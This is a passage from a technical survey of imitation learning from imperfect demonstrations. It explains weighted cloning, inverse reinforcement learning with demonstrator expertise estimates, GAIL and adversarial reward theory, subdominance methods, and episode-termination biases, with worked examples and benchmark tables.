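η · E_G[−log d] + E_M[−log(1 − d)] − η · E_G[−log(1 − d)],

where E_G and E_M are averages over the two sets and η is an assumed proportion of good steps in M. The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term puts on good steps hidden in M. The discriminator also receives the policy's current log π(a|s) as an input, which helps it recognize good actions as the policy improves. The policy then minimizes

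E_G[−log π(a|s) · (α − η/(d(1 − d)))] + E_M[−log π(a|s) · 1/(1 − d)].

In the mixed set, a step with d = 0.9 has a weight of 10 and a step with d = 0.1 has a weight of about 1.1. Suppose 10% of the actions recorded in some state are good and score 0.9, while the other 90% are bad and score 0.1. The good actions then make up half the weighted data, so their probability rises from 10% to 50%. Bad steps never drop out, because the weight cannot fall below 1. The constant α must be large enough to keep the weights on G positive.

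The score d measures resemblance to G, not return. If G comes from one demonstrator, perfect weights would turn M into more data from that demonstrator, so the weighting would not train the learner to outperform the demonstrations in G.

Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, start from the same two kinds of data but compare occupancies, meaning how often a policy visits each state-action pair. *CEIL* (2023) writes out the quantity that their method maximizes:

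−KL(d^π ‖ d^G) − α · KL(d^π ‖ d^M).

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here d^π, d^G and d^M are the occupancies of the learner, the good demonstrator and the mixed data. The first term is largest when the learner matches the good demonstrator, and the second keeps the learner close to the recorded behavior. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the procedure as turning a discriminator's output into a stand-in reward, fitting a value function to that reward, and then doing weighted cloning.

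### When extra data helps

The simplest way to use a mixed set is to pool it with the good recordings and clone everything. In *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) show that with unlimited data this can leave a shortfall of about (1 − η) times the difference in return between the good demonstrator and the source of the rest, where η is the fraction of trajectories that are good. For the robot, pooling equal numbers of perfect walks and A's walks gives a policy that pauses one time in nine and has an average return of −9, one below the optimum.

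Pooling does no such damage if the extra recordings contain none of the states that the good demonstrator visits, because bad actions compete with good ones only when both are recorded in the same state.

Li and colleagues tested this on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with one good trajectory each. In one set of tests, the extra data came from the training history of a reinforcement learning agent, and cloning the pooled data beat cloning the good trajectory alone. In the other, the extra data mixed clean trajectories with copies that had the same states but noisy actions, and cloning the pooled data did worse. DWBC and DemoDICE each did well in only one set. Another method, which weights the pooled data to make it look as if the good demonstrator had produced all of it, did well in both.

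They also prove that such weights are useless if the discriminator can score every state-action pair independently of all others. Only pairs that already appear in the good set would then score well, so the mixed set would add nothing. All the benefit comes from the discriminator scoring unfamiliar steps by their similarity to good ones, and those scores can be wrong. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that discriminators become biased when good recordings are much scarcer than mixed ones, as they usually are.

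A good step can also look nothing like the steps in the good set. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weights based on resemblance discard such steps. It proposes weighting by estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) includes a version of DWBC that also learns from negative examples. It adds a second discriminator for recordings marked as bad and scores each step by the difference between the two discriminators' outputs.

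### Estimating each demonstrator's bias and randomness

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do without a good set. Their method, IRLEED, needs to know only which demonstrator made which recording. It assumes that demonstrator i acts according to

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i · Q_i(s,a)),

where Q_i is the long-run value of an action under the reward r + ε_i. The true reward r is common to everyone. The bias ε_i is what demonstrator i mistakenly adds to it, and the precision β_i is how reliably the demonstrator picks the action with the highest value. For two actions whose values differ by 1, β = 1.4 produces A's four-to-one preference. B would have a very high β and a bias that makes the neighboring row look attractive.

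The method estimates r and every ε_i and β_i jointly, choosing the values that make the recordings most probable. It repeatedly predicts how each demonstrator would behave under the current estimates, then corrects the estimates where the predictions differ from the recordings. Demonstrators with a high β_i have more influence on r. If the modeled demonstrator scores higher than the real one under the estimated reward, the method lowers β_i.

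A demonstrator's behavior depends only on the sum r + ε_i, so the recordings alone cannot separate the reward from the bias. IRLEED penalizes large biases, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into r. From three demonstrators with B's habit, it would therefore learn the detour as part of the task. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward. In their simulated tests, they drew each demonstrator's bias independently at random, which favors the method.

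Two of these tests were Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land. Each setting had three demonstrators. The table gives average offline returns as a multiple of the best demonstrator's return. IQ is a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats all the recordings as coming from one demonstrator.

| Demonstrators | Cartpole: average demonstrator | Cartpole: IQ | Cartpole: IRLEED | Lander: average demonstrator | Lander: IQ | Lander: IRLEED |
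|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and biased | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.56 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Random only | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in five of the six flawed settings. In the sixth, Cartpole with random demonstrators, the best demonstrator already had the maximum return of 500. The largest ratios come from weak demonstrators. The best demonstrators in the first row scored only 260 and 171, which puts IRLEED's returns at roughly 405 and 230. Those returns are below the 500 and 277 that the best demonstrators scored in the last row.

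IQ also did far better than the average demonstrator, although Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that a simpler form of inverse reinforcement learning only matches that average. Fitting one policy to three demonstrators with different flaws may already remove some of their errors.

The Hopper result is weaker. The data were one trajectory from each of three programs, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ on the mixture but worse than when it trained on the best trajectory alone.

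### Imitating actions the demonstrator may have meant

Weighting keeps or discards recorded actions. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, by Sagheb and Losey (2025), also considers actions close to the recorded ones, on the theory that a person with an unsteady hand meant to do something slightly different. For each recorded action a, their method Counter-BC considers every action a′ within a radius Δ and minimizes

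−Σ π̂(a′|s) · log π(a′|s),

where π̂ is the policy π rescaled to sum to 1 over those nearby actions. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks some action within the radius, and it doesn't matter which. If two recordings of nearly the same state show torques of 0.2 and 0.4 and Δ is 0.15, any torque from 0.25 to 0.35 satisfies both. The learner can settle on 0.3, which nobody demonstrated.

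The method is ordinary cloning when Δ = 0, but when Δ is very large, any consistent policy fits, including useless ones. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting low and increasing Δ gradually, but choosing the best value requires trying out the resulting policies, which a strictly offline learner cannot do. Nothing in the method corrects B, either, because B's actions are already perfectly consistent.

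In the main experiment, 20 people each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-center. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings, trained each method on random samples of 200 to 3,200 steps, and ran 50 tests per method. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than plain cloning, Sasaki and Yamashina's method, and ILEED, an earlier method related to IRLEED. ILEED was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on information about who made each recording, which it lacked here. In simulation, Sasaki and Yamashina's method sometimes performed best when the demonstrator was usually optimal but occasionally acted at random, as theory would predict.

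These tests compare learning methods with one another. They show that Counter-BC can beat plain cloning, but not that the robot plays better than its average teacher, let alone the best one.

### Critiques in words

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, argue that a single weight conveys too little, because it can mark a step as bad without showing what would have been better. They label every recorded step with a short three-part text covering progress on the task, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. Hand-designed rules choose the phrases based on features such as the distance to an object.

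A small language model then learns to predict the label from the state and action, using both good and mixed recordings. Yang and colleagues freeze this model and train the policy on the good recordings with the loss

cloning loss + λ · max(0, L(policy's action) − L(demonstrator's action)).

Here L is the language model's average −log probability for the demonstrator's label, given an action. The method penalizes the policy when its action makes that label less likely than the demonstrator's own action does. The penalty falls to zero once the policy's action fits the label as well as the demonstrator's, so the method trains the policy to match the good demonstrator but gives no reward for doing better.

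The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds with 50 attempts each. Plain cloning used only the good recordings. ILID, another recent method, adds steps from the mixed set that lead to states like those in the good set.

| Task | Plain cloning | DWBC | DemoDICE | ILID | Language critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 79.6 | 85.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| Parking a car | 96.4 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 96.8 |
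| Sweeping a block | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Closing a box | 54.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| Pushing two blocks | 34.4 | 26.0 | 3.6 | 28.4 | 47.2 |
| Inserting a peg | 66.4 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| Hammering | 96.0 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 90.4 | 99.2 |
| Moving a ball | 70.8 | 48.0 | 65.2 | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Average | 71.8 | 67.1 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 79.2 |

DWBC and DemoDICE, which also used the mixed data, did worse on average than plain cloning, which did not. Language critiques beat plain cloning on all eight tasks, but on four of them the gain was two points or less, well within the variation between seeds. The clear gains were in sweeping, closing the box and pushing two blocks. Several strategies work for pushing two blocks, and DemoDICE almost always failed at that task.

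The rules behind the labels add substantial information, because someone who knew the task had to write down what counts as progress and as a good action. When Yang and colleagues had a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write the labels for the box task instead, success fell from 80.4% to 55.2%. Randomly shuffled labels gave 55.6%, and plain cloning gave 54.8%. As in the air hockey study, the method was compared only with other learning methods, so the results show an advantage over cloning but not over any demonstrator.

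### Learning from retries

People who steer robots often fumble, notice and try again. Cloning such a recording teaches the robot the fumble along with the recovery, but discarding it means the robot can't learn the recovery from it. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, separate the two by having an annotator mark only the moment when a correction begins.

Their method, ReTVL, trains a value model to estimate from camera images how far the task has advanced, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most of a successful recording, the target simply rises with time. Around each marked retry, the model instead learns from pairs of moments that the value should be lower near the retry than shortly before or after it. For each short sequence of actions, the change in value r then sets the weight in the cloning loss:

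weight = (r − μ + 2σ)/(4σ), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the dataset. A sequence with average progress has a weight of 0.5, and one that falls two standard deviations short has a weight of 0. The fumble therefore loses influence, while the recovery, during which the value rises, gains it.

Qin and colleagues trained the value model on 30 annotated recordings per task and used it to weight a separate set of 80 or 200 recordings of mixed quality. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained by plain cloning and with policies trained using weights from RECAP, a value model that learns only from progress. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts on a real robot arm.

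| Task | Plain cloning | RECAP weights | ReTVL weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stacking blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Folding a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

With 20 attempts per task, a difference of three or four successes could be luck, but over all 80 attempts ReTVL succeeded 64 times, RECAP 50 times and plain cloning 33 times. As intended, both ReTVL and RECAP also gave less weight to sequences that annotators had marked as mistakes. The average weight on these sequences was 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with RECAP, compared with 1 in plain cloning.

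The comparison did not include the people who recorded the demonstrations, so ReTVL's advantage, too, is over plain cloning. An operator who fumbles and recovers still completes the task, so these success rates would not show whether a policy that skips the fumble is faster than its demonstrator.

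## Adversarial rewards and why they usually aim at the demonstrator's level

Adversarial imitation learning lets the learner act in its environment and trains a discriminator to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. It then rewards the learner for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, which is modeled on a technique for generating realistic images.

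### The training loop

GAIL starts with a set of demonstrations and two randomly initialized neural networks, one for the policy and one for the discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator's output D(s,a), a number between 0 and 1, to increase the average of log D over the demonstrator's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's. D then estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.
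3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D).
4. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, so that actions followed by a high total of these rewards become more likely.

A pair with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3, while a pair with D = 0.1 gets 0.1. Ho and Ermon define D the other way around, as the probability that a pair came from the learner, but the algorithm is the same. Because the reward estimates are noisy, GAIL limits how much each update can change the policy.

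The total in step 4 includes rewards from later time steps, so an action that resembles the demonstrator's but leads to unfamiliar states earns less reward overall. This discourages the drift that compounds errors in cloning.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using short demonstrations of about 50 steps each from programs trained on the true reward. They scaled the results so that random actions scored 0 and the demonstrator 1. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, it matched the demonstrator with every dataset size, while cloning never scored above 0.6. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on only one task, moving a simple arm to a target. GAIL's weakness was that it needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true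 reward.

### Why perfect training stops at the demonstrator

For a fixed policy, calculus gives the best possible discriminator. If d_E(s,a) and d_π(s,a) are the shares of their steps that the demonstrator and the learner spend on a pair, it outputs

D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / (d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)).

With this discriminator, the sum in step 2 equals a constant plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. Policy training minimizes this sum, so perfect training ends when the learner's occupancy equals the demonstrator's. D is then 0.5 everywhere, and every pair gets the same reward of 0.69.

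GAIL can train a learner that is already better than its demonstrator to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. In the example of the robot on the floor of squares, suppose the learner always moves right, which earns the highest possible true return, while the recordings come from demonstrator A, who pauses one time in five. In each of the eight squares, moving right makes up 10% of A's steps and pausing 2.5%. For the learner, moving right makes up 12.5% and pausing nothing. The best discriminator gives moving right a D of 10/22.5, or 0.44, and a reward of 0.59. It gives pausing a D of 1 and an unlimited reward, so GAIL would train the learner to pause.

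Equal occupancies also imply equal policies. Ho and Ermon use the fact that dividing a state-action pair's occupancy by the total occupancy of its state gives the probability of taking that action there, so only one policy has a given occupancy. A learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy therefore gets the same return as the demonstrator under every reward, including the true one.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" proves a similar result for inverse reinforcement learning in general. If a method can infer any reward, and reinforcement learning then maximizes that reward plus a bonus for randomness in the policy (entropy), the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy. Inferring a reward is therefore not enough to outperform the demonstrator.

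One reward that fits A perfectly is the logarithm of A's action probabilities, about −0.22 for moving right and −1.61 for pausing. With the entropy bonus, the best policy under this reward pauses exactly as often as A. If the learner drops the bonus and maximizes the reward alone, it always moves right and scores −8. This amounts to choosing the demonstrator's most common action, so it does not help with demonstrator B. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) notes that a learner can optimize such a reward further than any demonstration did, but warns that a few very bad demonstrations can distort the reward.

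### Rewards and their opposites

Many adversarial methods fit one general form. They look for the policy π that solves

min over π of max over r in R of [J_r(demonstrator) − J_r(π)],

where R is a class of candidate rewards and J_r is the expected return under reward r. The inner maximum finds the reward that makes the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. GAIL adds a penalty on the reward to this form.

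A learner that copies the demonstrator has a gap of zero under every reward, so the solution can't be worse than zero. It can be better only if some policy beats the demonstrator under every candidate reward, which depends on the set of candidates, R. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, call R symmetric if it contains −r whenever it contains r. If R is symmetric, a policy that beats the demonstrator under r falls short by the same amount under −r. The maximum gap over R is then the size of the largest difference in either direction, which is never below zero, so copying the demonstrator is optimal.

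For example, let R contain rewards of −1 per step and +1 per step. A learner that walks straight to the goal beats demonstrator A by 2 under the first reward and loses by 2 under the second. The method therefore scores it 2 below a learner that hesitates as often as A.

GAIL's rewards are all positive, so if r is one of them, −r is not. But if every episode has the same length, adding a constant to a reward doesn't change how policies compare, so a constant minus r can replace −r. If episodes can end early, the constant matters, and a learner may get more reward just by keeping the episode going.

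The matching is less strict when the class of rewards is small and symmetric. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's early method uses only rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, such as speed or the number of collisions. The largest gap then depends only on the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature totals, so policies with the same totals count as equal even if they behave differently. If the true reward is such a sum, these policies also have the same true return. If it isn't, the learner could do better or worse than the demonstrator, and the method doesn't favor doing better.

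Adding another term to the adversarial reward can shift the optimum away from the demonstrator's policy, as Zhao and colleagues do with a reward for novelty.

### Reaching the demonstrator with fewer recordings

An adversarial learner that aims only at the demonstrator's level can still be worth using if it reaches that level with less data. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain when it does. In each round, their method, MB-AIL, runs the current policy, updates the reward to favor the demonstrator over the learner's past behavior, and fits a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then plans a new policy using the most favorable model consistent with the data.

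The demonstrations only have to narrow down the reward, because the learner finds out how the environment works by acting in it. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, whereas for cloning it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Suppose the demonstrator is heading for one of the 100 squares in a maze, and the learner does not know which. There are 100 candidate rewards (logarithm 4.6). If each square allows four moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies (logarithm about 139). Ignoring constants, the guarantee for MB-AIL requires about a thirtieth as many demonstrations as cloning. With only one candidate reward, it requires none, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

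Cloning can still be the better choice if the demonstrator is deterministic but the environment is random. It only has to copy actions, so the number of recordings it needs is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in return. An adversarial method has to estimate the demonstrator's occupancy from episodes that vary by chance, and its guarantee requires a number proportional to 1/ε². Reducing the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many recordings with cloning and 100 times as many with an adversarial method.

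Li, Zhou and Zhang tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrations per task. The table shows average returns over three seeds. OPT-AIL is an earlier adversarial method that does not learn a model of the environment.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
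| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

All three adversarial methods beat cloning on every task, but none reached the demonstrator's average. MB-AIL came within 5% of it on Hopper and about 1% on Humanoid. GAIL scored only 27% of the demonstrator's return on Humanoid, although Ho and Ermon reported a full match. The results evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

When each task is a single decision, a small class of rewards can help even without any interaction. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many correct answers, such as math problems with differently worded solutions. They show that cloning can fail here because it also has to learn which correct answers the demonstrator prefers, while their method only has to learn what makes an answer correct. The number of examples their method needs to do nearly as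 well as the demonstrator grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and doesn't depend on how many correct answers there are.

In the newest theoretical work, *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) combine two penalties that practical adversarial methods already use. One is on the square of the reward, and the other is on moving away from a reference policy, which might come from cloning. The squared penalty keeps chance patterns in a small dataset from producing large rewards. The authors prove that with N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/N + 1/K, even if the demonstrator acts randomly. Halving the error then takes twice as much data, rather than the four times as much needed under the usual guarantees for general adversarial methods.

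But this error includes the penalties. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the faster rate does not carry over directly to the difference in return between the learner and the demonstrator. The reference policy can move the solution away from the demonstrator's behavior, and weakening the penalties to reduce this effect makes the guarantee worse.

### Knowing which features are good

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) got past the demonstrator's level by excluding each reward's opposite from the reward class. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but the designer also knows that more of any feature is never worse. The weights are therefore nonnegative, and they add up to 1.

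Suppose the demonstrator's totals for two features are 3 and 2, and another policy achieves 4 and 3. With a weight of w on the first feature and 1 − w on the second, the demonstrator's return is 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w, and the other policy's return is 4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + w. The other policy is better by 1 whatever w is, so the learner can choose it without knowing the weights.

A third policy, with totals of 6 and 1, beats the demonstrator only if w is above a quarter, and loses by 1 if all the weight is on the second feature. Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that minimize its advantage over the demonstrator. The learner chooses the policy with totals of 4 and 3 because it has a guaranteed advantage of 1, and mixing in the third policy would reduce that guarantee. If w were actually 0.9, the third policy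 would beat the demonstrator by 2.6, while the chosen policy would beat it by only 1.

The guaranteed advantage, called the value of the game, is never negative. With enough demonstrations and computation, the learner's return is at least the demonstrator's plus this value, minus a small error. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features, finds the best policy for those weights, and compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's. It then shifts weight toward the features where the policy compares worst and repeats. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it found.

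If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. In the example, the demonstrator's totals become 3, 2, −3 and −2, and the better policy's become 4, 3, −4 and −3. The better policy now loses by 1 if the opponent puts all the weight on a negated feature. The value of the game falls to zero, and the learner again only matches the demonstrator.

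They tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. "Matching" in the table is Abbeel and Ng's method.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
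| Matching, fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Known signs, fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching, bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Known signs, bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Known signs, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner drove much better than the bad demonstrator, but it drove the same way with no demonstrations, so the improvement came from the designer's choice of features. The fast demonstrator did influence the result. The learner kept the high speed, even though this meant some collisions, because a slower policy would have scored worse than the demonstrator under a reward that put all the weight on speed.

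The method also needs features that capture what matters. When Ho and Ermon ran a neural-network version of this game on Ant, its policies did consistently worse than random actions.

### Beating each demonstration

Syed and Schapire measure their learner against the demonstrator's average performance, which bad demonstrations lower. Ziebart and colleagues compare the learner with each demonstration separately. They use cost features, for which lower is better, and look for behavior that is at least as good as a demonstration on every feature. Such behavior is no worse than the demonstration under any nonnegative weighting of the features, even if the weights differ from one demonstration to the next.

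Beating every demonstration on every feature is often impossible, so they measure how far the learner falls short. The subdominance of a trajectory ξ with respect to a demonstration ξ̃ is

Σ_k max(0, α_k · (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1),

where f_k is the total for cost k and α_k is a positive number that the method adjusts. A cost adds nothing to the sum once the learner beats the demonstration on it by at least 1/α_k.

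Suppose a learner lands a spacecraft with costs of 3 for distance from the pad and 4 for spinning, and both α's are 1. A good demonstration has costs of 5 and 4. The learner beats it on distance by enough to add nothing to the subdominance, but ties it on spinning, which adds 1. A bad demonstration with costs of 9 and 9 adds nothing, because the learner beats it by a wide margin on both. The learner can therefore reduce the subdominance only by spinning less than the good demonstration. A method that matched the average demonstration would aim for costs of 7 and 6.5, which are much worse than the learner's current costs.

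Ziebart and colleagues applied this to people moving a computer cursor to a target. Their method beat 78% of the human demonstrations on every cost feature at once. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning beat 50%, or 72% after they removed some of the poor demonstrations from its training data.

### Focused satisficing

This earlier method learns weights for the costs and then computes the best behavior for those weights, which is impractical in many tasks. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) trains a policy on the subdominance directly. The term "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions settle for acceptable results instead of the best ones. The algorithm runs the policy, compares the trajectory's costs with those of the demonstrations, and uses reinforcement learning to reduce the subdominance.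 Variants work offline, compare short snippets of behavior, or learn the cost features.

Each of five tasks has 100 demonstrations from a poorly trained program. There are also demonstrations of landings by inexperienced people using a game controller. The table gives true returns, with the learners' returns averaged over three seeds. The average demonstration return is calculated from a held-out set, and the best is from the full collection.

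| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | Focused satisficing, online | Focused satisficing, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 70 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | 164 | 256 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 671 | 601 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,283 | 1,595 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 4,293 | 526 | 489 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
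| Lunar Lander, human | 173 | 303 | −75 | −254 | 193 | −487 |

The online version beat the average demonstration in every comparison and the best demonstration on Cartpole and HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker2d, it scored less than half of what the best demonstration did. It beat the human players by only 20 points, and their returns had a standard deviation of 118. A method that learns from ranked demonstrations did better on Hopper, scoring 2,657 with the same cost features.

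Much of the improvement may come from information in those features. For HalfCheetah, the costs were three versions of the inverse of forward speed, plus a cost for control effort. The true reward depends on the same two things, so the designers had already built nearly everything about it into the features. The version with learned features avoids this but needs labels marking some demonstrations as better than others. It was also erratic, achieving the best return of any method on Walker2d but failing on both versions of Lunar Lander.

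Shah and colleagues also compared how often a learner's trajectory and a randomly chosen demonstration beat a demonstration on every cost. On Hopper, GAIL's trajectories did so 6.4 times as often as the demonstrations, the highest ratio of any method, yet GAIL's true return was below the demonstrations' average. The costs add up over a trajectory, so falling over early may reduce them while also cutting short the true reward.

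GAIL beat the average demonstration on three rows and the best demonstration on two, although perfect training would only have matched the average. On Cartpole, this may be partly because the true reward is for staying up and GAIL's reward can favor survival. Favoring survival cannot explain the gain on HalfCheetah, where every episode runs to the end. Cloning, which has no discriminator, also nearly doubled the average there, which suggests that a single network had smoothed out some of the demonstrations' random mistakes. Such gains depend on training that does not reproduce the demonstrator exactly, which can also lower performance. On Hopper and Walker2d, GAIL and cloning both did worse than the average demonstration.

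## How the end of an episode can inflate results from learned rewards

A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and some maze episodes end when the agent reaches the goal. Reinforcement learning algorithms need a value for what comes afterward, and many implementations use zero. This is usually harmless with the true reward, because the task's designer set the other rewards with that zero in mind. But with a learned reward, zero may be much better or much worse than the return the agent could get by continuing.

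The episode for the robot on the floor of squares ends at the goal or after 100 steps. If the learned reward is 0.69 at every step, whatever the robot does, walking straight to the goal earns 8 × 0.69, or about 5.5, while standing still for 100 steps earns 69. If the reward is −0.69 instead, standing still totals −69 and the direct walk only −5.5, so the robot goes straight to the goal and beats demonstrators A and B without having learned anything from either.

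In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how two biases arise in adversarial imitation: survival bias, a tendency to prolong the episode, and termination bias, a tendency to cut it short.

### Three formulas for the reward

GAIL's reward depends on D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Implementations convert D into a reward in different ways:

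| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Prolongs episodes |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Ends episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Ends episodes while D is low |

All three formulas give higher rewards to pairs that resemble the demonstrator's. But −log(1 − D) is never negative, so an extra step never lowers the total reward. This suits Hopper, whose true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, but not a task that the agent should finish quickly. With log D, every extra step lowers the total, which suits the quick task but not Hopper.

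Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, uses the difference of the two logarithms, which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained learner is easy to tell from the demonstrator, so D starts low and most early rewards are negative. Learners then often end the episode to avoid more penalties instead of imitating the demonstrator.

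### Why the learner prefers to loop

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner can also step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first move, reaching the goal in four moves instead of two.

Suppose the discriminator has trained on a learner that makes this loop. The demonstrator's moves are half start-to-middle and half middle-to-goal. The learner's are half start-to-middle, a quarter backward and a quarter middle-to-goal. The best discriminator therefore gives D = 0.5 for start-to-middle, 0 for moving back and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 for entering the goal. Under −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

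- direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78
- loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

By looping, the learner collects the start-to-middle reward twice. The loop also delays the final reward by two steps, but this lowers its discounted value by only about 0.02. The paper reports smaller rewards, 0.3 and 0.477, because it uses base-10 logarithms. This shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the loop still has the higher total. With these rewards, the direct route would have the higher total only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

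Even a learner that already copied the demonstrator perfectly could earn more by switching to the loop. D would be 0.5 for both of the demonstrator's moves, so the direct route would earn 1.38 and the loop at least 2.05. Ho and Ermon's proof that perfect training ends at the demonstrator's occupancy doesn't rule this out, because it treats every policy as acting forever. When episodes can end, the discriminator compares shares of steps, which carry no information about an episode's length, while reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of every step.

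### A learned reward for the state after the end

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* remedies this by treating the episode as if it continued in an "absorbing state" that the agent can never leave. The method adds this state to the end of both the demonstrator's and the learner's recordings, marks it with an extra input, and sets all its other inputs to zero. The discriminator scores the absorbing state like any other, and the learner keeps receiving that reward instead of zero.

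In the three-state task, suppose D is 0.5 for the demonstrator's two moves and the absorbing state, and 0 for moving back. The direct route now earns 0.69 at every step forever, for a discounted total of about 69.3. The loop earns the same except for one step without reward, so its total is about 68.6 and the learner gains nothing by looping. In Hopper, a demonstrator that rarely falls also rarely reaches the absorbing state, so D is low there for a learner that falls often, and the learner gets little reward for falling.

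Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. GAIL with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely, while their method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. But their published algorithm also uses the difference formula, so the absorbing state may not explain all of the improvement.

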